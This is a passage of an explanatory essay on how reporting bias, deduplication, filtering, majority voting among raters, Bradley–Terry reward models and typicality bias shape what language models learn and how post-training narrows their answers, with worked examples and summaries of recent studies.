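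Kamath and colleagues tested how reporting bias affects models that match images with captions. Someone who captions a photo of a dog and a cat rarely adds that the dog is left of the cat, or that there are no parrots. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one web collection described where things were in relation to each other. They then compared 32 models trained on 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. More data and larger models brought no improvement on questions about position or about before and after, and very little on negation.

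In one experiment, people captioned 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a widely used dataset, 2 captions in 100 contained a real negation and 2 described an order in time. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. So people could easily supply the missing information but hadn't thought it worth including. This is good evidence about the cause, though the most capable models in the comparison date from 2024. Several of those scored above 95% on position, but the best reached only 65% on negation. Their developers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't check whether they had collected better captions.

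The closest test of what language models learn about popularity uses OLMo, whose developers published its whole corpus. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often the corpus mentioned various people, places and things, and asked models which were more popular. The models' judgements followed these counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models also lean towards well-known names in multiple-choice questions, which can produce wrong answers because the correct answer in the datasets it used was often less popular than the wrong ones.

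Behaviour is harder to test than fame, because few open corpora come with a matching record of what the writers did. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models with ten sources of American statistics on subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. One of their methods asks a model a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with the share in a national survey. The models did poorly overall. This method may understate what a model has learned, because models can describe distributions they fail to reproduce, but anyone who uses repeated answers to simulate a population will get the same distortions.

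*Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) had models simulate ordinary days for various groups of people. The simulated schedules had a correlation of 0.53 with real time-use data from diaries, which rose to 0.91 when the researchers gave the models such data. Reporting bias would explain the lower correlation, since few people describe an ordinary day hour by hour. The paper's explanation is that the models reason from each person's needs, which makes individual actions coherent but doesn't reproduce how a population spends its time. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

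Some text can help correct the bias in the rest. The corpus may include official statistics, and researchers have written large collections of obvious facts for models to learn. But a model trained on the sentence "diners tip after nine meals in ten" may answer a direct question about tipping correctly and still write stories in which nobody tips.

The probability a model gives a sentence is also a poor measure of whether the event it describes could happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give a possible but unusual word a higher probability than an impossible one. Models did much worse when the impossible word was related in meaning to the rest of the sentence. But a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while making a prediction, can contain better information than its output probabilities. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found a pattern in that activity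 that correlates very well with people's judgements of how likely an event is, and less well with other features of the sentence.

### Duplicates and filters

Developers change the counts before training begins. In the earlier case, 70 passages continued with A and 30 with B. Suppose one of the B passages is a notice that 50 other websites copied word for word. B now has 80 of the 150 passages, a majority of 53%, although no new person wrote it. If the developer removes exact copies, B falls back to 30%.

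Removing copies is usually sensible, but it involves a judgement about what repetition means. Thousands of people may repeat a proverb because they agree with it, while a program may paste the same legal notice on thousands of pages. Software that matches text treats both as duplicates. Removing the copies shifts what the model learns from how often a sentence appears towards how many different sentences people have written.

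Developers can also repeat some sources on purpose. OpenAI reported that GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text. On average, a sentence from Wikipedia was therefore used almost eight times as often as a sentence from the web text. OpenAI had also selected the web pages by how closely they resembled reference texts it considered good. Repeating Wikipedia probably made the model more accurate, because encyclopedia editors check facts more carefully than most people who post online, but it also gave much more weight to the habits of a fairly small group of editors.

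Filters for harmful content can also remove text that condemns harm. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) tested three models as labellers of toxic text for a pretraining corpus and found that they were generally very sensitive to any description of violent events. A developer who discarded everything with a high toxicity score would remove threats, but also news reports and survivors' accounts, including passages that condemn violence.

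Some people also write more than others. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* points out that training data systematically under-represent or misrepresent minorities, even before a model amplifies the dominant patterns. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports a Western bias in models' moral judgements and says that models reproduce the dominant norms of their corpora. "Most people think X" can therefore mean that most of the retained text, weighted by a developer's choices, expresses X.

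### Learning that something is common and condemned

Text records events, but it also contains praise, blame and rules. Of the 50 posts about untipped meals, perhaps 46 are complaints. A model trained on them has to predict the complaint as well as the event, so it will learn to continue "They left no tip, which was" with "rude". Although the training objective has no term for approval, writers express approval so often that learning what they approve of helps the model predict the next word.

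This is a serious objection to the idea that pretraining can only teach a model to confuse what is common with what is proper, and experience supports the objection. In 2016, safety researchers described a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside, and they expected such common-sense limits to be hard to specify. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* observes that a language model already gets the distinction right, without anyone teaching it case by case.

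A model that learns how often writers express approval can distinguish common behaviour from accepted behaviour, but that frequency doesn't establish whether people are right to accept it. If nearly every writer in a corpus condemned lending money at interest, the model would learn that condemnation as well as it learns the one about tips.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that models distinguish what people do from what is right. The researchers described someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and varied how serious the crime was. They asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. In the models' answers, reporting was right in more than 90% of cases on average, but people did it in only about half. For one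 burglary by a witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would keep people from doing it.

The models' answers about their own conduct followed what they called right rather than what they expected people to do. A model that treated common behaviour as right would have given similar answers to all three questions. The researchers had no data on how often real witnesses report such crimes, so the result does not show that "about half" is correct. All six models had gone through post-training, and the paper's comparison of differently trained versions of OLMo suggests that this stage contributes to the gap. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) attributes the same kind of shift to alignment training.

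Most models also avoid the opposite mistake of condemning whatever is unusual. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate short descriptions of misconduct, including acts that broke only a social norm. Models from most developers scored these acts at about zero on average, but Meta's models and the Grok models rated them at least as severely as people did.

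It is less clear how models internally distinguish what is frequent from what is a norm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could read moral categories from a model's internal activity, although nobody had trained it to represent them. Its review of earlier work also describes these representations as brittle, since models may endorse a principle and then contradict it when judging a concrete case, or adapt their justifications to the political identity a prompt suggests.

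*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) looked for the parts responsible in 14 models and located certain attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text. The researchers tested these heads on pairs of descriptions. In some pairs, one person behaved better than another. In others, one version was better for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as being well rather than having a cold. The heads carried only about a fifth more of the effect on the pairs about conduct than on the other pairs. Removing them reduced the models' preference on moral pairs by more than removing any of the random sets of heads did, but in only 6 of the 14 models. The parts found so far seem to respond largely to good and bad in general, and only partly to right and wrong.

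Reporting bias can also distort what a model learns about approval. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave 871 Americans and six models short accounts of people breaking everyday norms, and asked what onlookers would do and what they should do. People often expected onlookers to do nothing, giving that answer 22% of the time for family and close friends, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation. Their answers also matched people's less well on what acquaintances and close friends should do than on what they would do. When asked what onlookers should do, the models moved from gossip to open confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

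Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint, though they also name post-training and safety policies as possible causes. They tested only post-trained models, so they couldn't tell which cause mattered most. The training-text explanation fits the restaurant example well, because a diner who follows someone into the car park for leaving no tip is more likely to post about it than one who notices and keeps quiet.

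## Majority preferences in training labels

Post-training adds people's judgments to what a model has learned from text, and the majority's preference can become the model's target in two ways. Some developers have several raters label the same item and keep the label most of them chose. Others collect a single judgment on each pair of answers and fit a reward model to many thousands of these judgments. A language model trained with that reward model can give the majority's answer almost every time, even though the developers never take a vote.

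### Voting on each item

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 online posts, each of which three paid raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two raters choose "hate speech" and the third chooses "offensive", a majority vote records the post as hate speech, just as it would if all three had agreed. A model trained only on the recorded labels therefore gets no information about the disagreement.

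Developers often treat the majority preference among raters as the norm. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects reduce a split between raters to a single winner and discard the rest as noise. A 60–40 split and a 95–5 split then produce the same label.

### Fitting a reward model to single judgments

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

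P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Under the formula, the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A, so equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the developer collects many comparisons of the two. The training program uses the same penalty as in pretraining, so the best prediction is again the true share:

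(1) The reward model gives A a probability of 0.6.

(2) The odds of A are therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

(3) So the reward gap r_A − r_B is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The reward model has kept a record of the minority, because a 95–5 split would have produced a gap of 2.94 instead. The minority disappears in the next step, when the developer trains the assistant to get high scores. A model that pursued nothing but the score might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model. The assistant's training then maximises

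average reward − β × D(trained model ‖ starting model),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the starting model gives each of them half the time. If the trained model gives A with probability x, the quantity to maximise is

x r_A + (1 − x) r_B − β [x ln(x/0.5) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.5)].

The slope of the training objective is zero when r_A − r_B = β ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the probability that the model gives A. With a reward gap r_A − r_B of 0.405 and a penalty weight β of 0.1, ln(x/(1 − x)) is 4.05. The odds of A are then e^4.05, or about 57.7 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time (57.7/58.7), although only 60% of raters preferred it.

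In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the general rule that the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. The rule also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model. They report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100.

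| Raters who prefer A | Trained model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β = 0.1, training has the same effect on this choice as sampling at a temperature of 0.1. But training builds the exaggeration into the model's probabilities, and raising the temperature afterwards corrects it poorly. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.4 to get more varied stories about a doctor, some of the text turned into fragments of code.

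The result still depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 1% of the time, the same training would bring A to about 37%, so an answer that most raters prefer can remain less common than one the model already gave often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happens even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

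All these figures describe the end point of training, and developers can reduce the effect by stopping earlier. The settings that Slocum and colleagues cite come from papers published between 2022 and 2024. Still, the direction of the effect fits what researchers have observed. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and others in which models often put more than 99% of their probability on a group's dominant opinion.

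### More than two answers

With two answers, the reward model always gives the majority's choice the higher score, but with three or more it may not, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting score equal to the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others.

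Suppose someone asks how much television to watch. Answer A gives a limit of two hours, B explains what the right amount depends on, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other forty percent rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
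| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to both alternatives. If the developer had first held a vote on each pair, A would have won both its contests and ranked first. Halpern and colleagues call this second method the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The two methods can therefore train a model towards different answers from the same raters' opinions.

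B's victory also depends on C. Without C, raters would compare only A and B, and A would win by 60 to 40. C is a poor paraphrase of B, and including it makes B look better because everyone prefers B to C. This matters in practice because developers usually generate the answers for comparison with a language model, which may produce many versions of whatever it writes most often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours. The correction still requires someone to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

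Raters can exploit the rule too. If A's sixty supporters pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%.

A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrower majority loves and others hate. This can be a sensible compromise, but Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that the method favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

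Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model free to give each answer any score. In practice, a reward model has to score every answer with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a later proof by Ge and others that such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. When the parameters are fitted, many other comparisons may outweigh one on which all raters agree.

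*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) sets out which voting rule each common training method amounts to. It lists the failure to follow majorities among the known defects that Bradley–Terry training inherits from the Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a method by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweights the comparisons so that the reward model follows majorities.

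Sometimes there is no consistent majority to follow. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* also cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if nothing restricts what their preferences can be. Real preferences usually have some structure, so cycles are a risk in practice but not necessarily almost certain.

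### What the labels leave out

A preference label does not record how much the rater cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else.

Suppose 80 out of 100 students each lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, because it wastes a little of their time, while the other 20 each gain ten units because they learn how to pay for college. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 120 units, but 80% of the labels are against it. If the chatbot starts out mentioning the grant half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1, after training it would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

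More labels of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that sees only such comparisons can always work out which answer has the higher average benefit. The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit when raters' differences are spread in the same way for every answer, which is plausible if the differences are mostly random. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences favours whoever holds the most extreme ones.

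The labels also don't show who is in the minority. Suppose 100 raters split 60–40 on each of ten questions. The same 40 people may be in the minority every time and lose on all ten, or the minority may be a different mix of people each time, so that a typical rater gets their way on about six. The data may look the same in both cases, because developers usually pool the labels without names. Similarly, a 50–50 split may come from two camps with strong opposite views or from people who don't care and choose at random.

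Asking each rater for more than one comparison would help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater in a population requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise labels. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each person are enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. They also mention using the time a rater takes to decide as a clue to how strongly the rater feels.

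### Three questions for a rater

One rater can honestly give different labels to the same item, depending on the question they are asked. Suppose a joke about a religion appears on a forum that bans insults to religious groups. An atheist rater may find the joke harmless, expect most people to be offended, and conclude that it follows the rules because it mocks a doctrine rather than the believers.

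The meaning of a majority label depends on the question raters were given. Raters asked "Does this offend you?" report their own reactions, so the majority label only shows which reaction is most common among them. Raters asked "Would most people find it offensive?" predict other people's reactions, which a survey could check. Raters asked "Does it break the forum's rule?" apply a written prescriptive norm. Their majority label is more like the verdict of a panel of judges, and a rater in the minority may simply have misread the rule.

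Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, recommended that dataset creators explicitly aim for one of two annotation paradigms and document which they used. In what they call the descriptive paradigm, raters give their own views and the dataset works as a survey of beliefs. In the prescriptive paradigm, raters apply one view that the guidelines spell out, so that a model can learn to apply it consistently.

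In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that raters labelled the same items differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether a rule had been violated. For example, if a forum bans aggressive posts, raters may call a post aggressive without judging that it breaks the ban. Models trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*. People apparently make allowances when they judge whether someone has broken a rule, so a model trained only on their descriptions will predict more violations than they would find.

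Written guidelines don't remove the ambiguity if nobody knows which guideline a rater had in mind. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) therefore proposes that raters record the guideline behind each label. This would also be useful for preference labels, since a rater asked which answer is "better" may go by their own taste, what they think users want, or the developer's instructions.

### Why raters disagree

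The usual term for the final label is "ground truth". *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers produce it. The review analyses 346 papers, selected by keyword search and then by reading from 30,897 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its main criticism is that researchers treat raters as noisy instruments for measuring a single right answer, and so mistake differences of outlook for errors.

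The review also found reasons to distrust agreement among raters. Raters who depend on the work may give the label they think the employer expects, because dissent can cost them money. Raters who check labels suggested by a machine tend to accept any that look plausible. The review can't show how common these problems are across the field, because its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which critics of the practice are more likely to use.

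Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the individual labels in HateXplain. The three raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 test posts with disagreement, every rater saw some harm, but some chose "hate speech" and others "offensive". Raters also marked the words that led to their decision. In 58% of the pairs who labelled these borderline posts differently, more than half of the words marked by either rater were marked by both, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. This overlap makes it more likely that the raters drew the line between offence and hatred in different places than that one of them missed the offending phrase. Three labels per post are too few to show whether culture or personal habit explains the difference.

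They then trained three classifiers. One learned from majority labels, one from the proportions of raters choosing each label, and one predicted individual raters' labels and averaged the predictions. All three did much worse on posts where raters had disagreed:

| Classifier learned from | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Confidence in its errors on borderline posts |
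| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Individual raters | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to the training can repair the damage. The accuracy figures are weak support for this, because they count the majority label as correct. When raters split 2–1, a rater picked at random from the three matches the majority only 67% of the time, so some drop in accuracy is inevitable. A method meant to preserve dissent will also score badly on a test that measures agreement with the majority. The last column is more informative, because it shows that the classifier that never saw any disagreement was the most confident when it was wrong. A moderator relying on it would have had the least warning that a post was contentious.

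Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, made the most direct attempt to separate raters' errors from differences in their values. They used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people each rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. For each rater, they fitted a small model made of readable rules, such as "unsafe if the chatbot asks a follow-up question about a harmful topic". They then compared these rules with rules fitted to experts' ratings and found several kinds of disagreement.

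Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, when the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others found a gap in the instructions, which did not say whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of refusing. Clearer instructions would help in both cases.

Raters also disagreed by demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most demographic groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn these concerns.

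The study cannot show how much of all disagreement comes from each cause. Each group's rules also came from a majority vote within the group, which hides dissenters there too. As a remedy, the study suggests adding the groups' extra rules to the majority's. The rules can only mark more conversations as unsafe, so this would help people who think the majority is too lax but not those who think it is too strict.

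### When a majority vote is fair

Raters make mistakes, and majority voting removes many of them. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, raters disagree 37% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random noise, which a developer would keep by preserving every disagreement.

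A vote also counts each rater once, so the developer doesn't have to decide whose judgment deserves extra weight. This is valuable because a developer who can set the weights can often determine the result.

But majority voting filters out a minority's standard in the same way it filters out errors. If 20% of raters apply a stricter standard, the majority vote of three raters will follow the more lenient one 90% of the time, and the majority vote of five will follow it 94% of the time. Adding raters makes the label a more reliable record of what most of them think, and makes the minority less likely to affect it.

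Majority voting does most harm when the minority knows something that the other raters don't. Suppose a post contains a coded insult to a group that makes up 5% of raters. Everyone in the group recognises it, but only 20% of other people do. A randomly chosen rater will call the post hateful with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, and a majority of three will do so only about 15% of the time. In 86% of cases, none of the three raters belongs to the group. With a hundred raters, the post would almost certainly be labelled harmless. Each rater's vote counts equally, but nearly all the harm from the mistake falls on the people the post insults.

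Muhumuza and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others that found that modelling the target group's ratings recovers information that majority labels lose. They recommend recruiting more raters from the communities concerned, with proper pay, warnings and psychological support, because the work exposes these raters to abuse aimed at them. Someone would still have to decide who speaks for a community, and its members may disagree.

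There is also evidence that language models' agreement with human raters often differs little between demographic groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared about 75,000 labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness from three language models with labels from people whose gender, education and, in most cases, race were known. The models' chance of agreeing with any group was between 46% and 55%. They agreed slightly more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, and slightly more with non-white raters in one of the toxicity datasets. The amount of disagreement among raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the raters' demographics did.

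The result makes it unlikely that these models consistently agree more with one broad demographic group than with others. It does not rule out mistakes like the one about the coded insult, because averages over thousands of texts and categories as broad as "non-white" would hide a mistake that affects one small group on a few posts.

### Alternatives to the majority

The simplest alternative is to change how many votes a label needs. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in African languages, gave priority to "hate" when four raters split evenly. In the example of the coded insult, requiring only one vote in three would catch the post 56% of the time, instead of 15% under a majority rule. It would also produce more false alarms. If 5% of raters would object to a harmless post, the one-vote rule flags it 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a majority. Which rule is better depends on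 whether it is worse to miss an insult or to remove an innocent post.

A developer can also train on the distribution of labels, so that a 2–1 split becomes two thirds and one third. The distribution shows how many annotators disagreed with the majority but not who they were. In the HateXplain experiment, training this way made the classifier somewhat less confident in its errors on borderline posts but no more accurate.

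Modelling each rater separately keeps their judgements distinct, but it is difficult when there are thousands of raters and many have labelled only a few items. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead grouped raters by how often they agreed with one another, without using information about their backgrounds. For a set of messages in Nigerian Pidgin, this sorted eleven raters into three clusters. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, classifiers trained on clusters performed significantly better than those trained on majority labels or individual raters. However, the researchers scored all the classifiers against the majority labels, so the result shows that clusters help predict the majority's judgements, but not whether they better represent raters in the minority.

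Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on preference labels to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without including which standard each rater had used in the model's input. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that would score badly on either standard, reduced this to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This method works well when one side's objection is a good reason for caution, but it would also penalise answers that some raters strongly dislike for bad reasons.

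Nash learning from human feedback trains a model, without scoring answers, so that no rival model's answers would win more than half of the comparisons against it. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, it has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average benefit. When preferences form a cycle, the trained model mixes the answers involved, but the method doesn't protect minorities in general. If there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model and one answer beats every other, the trained model always gives that answer, even if the margin is 51 to 49.

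Other methods aim for proportional results. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that rewards variety, so that a developer can adjust them separately. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out equally likely to give either, the right setting makes it give A 60% of the time. In their experiments, a setting between the usual one and full proportionality worked best, because quality fell as variety increased. Xiao and colleagues used a related method to reduce the mismatch between two small models and their reward models by 29% and 41%. An earlier version had made one of the models write nonsense. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that aligns a model in proportion to the groups in a population.

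Proportional answers suit questions on which reasonable people differ. Slocum and colleagues give the example of how best to reduce income inequality. A survey might find that 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the rest are divided among three other policies. A model that named each policy in proportion to its support would represent the public fairly across thousands of conversations, but each user would still hear only one view unless the model described several in the same answer. Proportional answers would be a mistake for arithmetic, because a user needs the right total no matter how many raters preferred a wrong one.

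## Raters' preference for familiar text

Raters sometimes prefer an answer because it resembles text they have often seen, even when it is no better than the alternative. Suppose they compare two equally good jokes about coffee. In one, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. In the other, cold brew is coffee that took a gap year to find itself. Raters who judge only quality should split about evenly. But if 60% choose the first because they have heard many puns like it and get it at once, the reward model will score it 0.41 higher, just as it would if they had chosen it for being funnier.

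In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use both jokes as examples of what they call typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text when quality is equal. They connect it with older findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

### From familiarity to reward

Zhang and colleagues measure how familiar an answer is by the probability a base model gives it, since base models give high probabilities to text that resembles their corpus. They then write the reward for an answer y as

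r(y) = q(y) + α ln p(y),

where q(y) is the answer's true quality, p(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, only quality counts. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally good answers gets the higher score, so frequency enters the reward as if it were quality.

Post-training then maximises this reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to p(y) × e^(r(y)/β), if the starting model has the base model's probabilities. Substituting the formula for the reward gives

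p(y) × e^(q(y)/β) × e^(α ln p(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β).

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels when their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The trained model's probabilities for these answers are therefore the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β, then rescaled.

Suppose three equally good answers have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The power is 3, and the cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. If the developer halves β to 0.05, the power becomes 5 and the first answer's probability rises to 0.92.

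### Estimating the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Compared with an answer one standard deviation less predictable than the other in its pair, an answer one standard deviation more predictable was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating.

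They also looked at four preference datasets, one labelled by GPT-4. Five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because good answers may be more predictable than bad ones.

The HelpSteer estimates are good evidence that α is positive, but they don't establish how much narrowing the bias causes. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to only 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1 the power is then 1.057, and the three answers end up at about 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19, almost where they started. For a one-token answer, the same α would give a power of 6.7 and raise the first answer to 0.97. So the bias could matter a lot for one-word answers,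 if the estimate carries over to them, but much less for essays.

### Models as judges

Language models that act as raters seem to have a similar bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that model judges rated predictable text more highly than people did, whether or not the judges had written it. This could explain why judges favour their own answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges gave each piece of text from their own model family about twice the probability they gave to text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%, although the predictable answers may also have been better.

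Other results suggest that familiarity plays a smaller role. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a weak correlation (about 0.3 to 0.4 in magnitude) between a judge's preference and how predictable the answers were. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the answers that each judge found most predictable, and the judges still favoured their own, clearly on a coding test but barely on a medical one. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the answers and the severity of the judge. But changing the label that told a judge who had written a text changed the score, which familiarity can't explain because the text was identical. Model judges probably favour predictable text, but this accounts for only part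 of their favouritism.

### How much variety models lose

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of various categories, such as trees, in a single word. Most models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses.

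People's answers vary much more than the models'. In an American survey from around 2004, 31% of students named oak first when listing trees. Across the 20 categories in both studies, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. When listing fruit, 14% of students named oranges first, while the models named them in only 3 of 828 answers. The comparison is loose, because the students made lists and the models gave one word. Countries were an exception. The United States was named by 66% of the students but appeared in only two of the models' 820 answers, and the rest were spread over Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

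Counting words in a corpus is a poor way to predict what a model will say. The models' favourite answer was the one that appears most often in the corpus in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th of 122. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because a rare word can still be a probable reply to "Pick a word".

Post-training does not always narrow answers this far. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories and V3.2 did so in 7. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the data it is supposed to match.

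### Describing and sampling

A model that keeps giving one answer may still have accurate information about the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. The model answered A in all 200 attempts. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered only B. It still gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution.

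The study measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model sampled one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. In some tasks the model gave one answer such a high probability that recovering a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum setting was 2.

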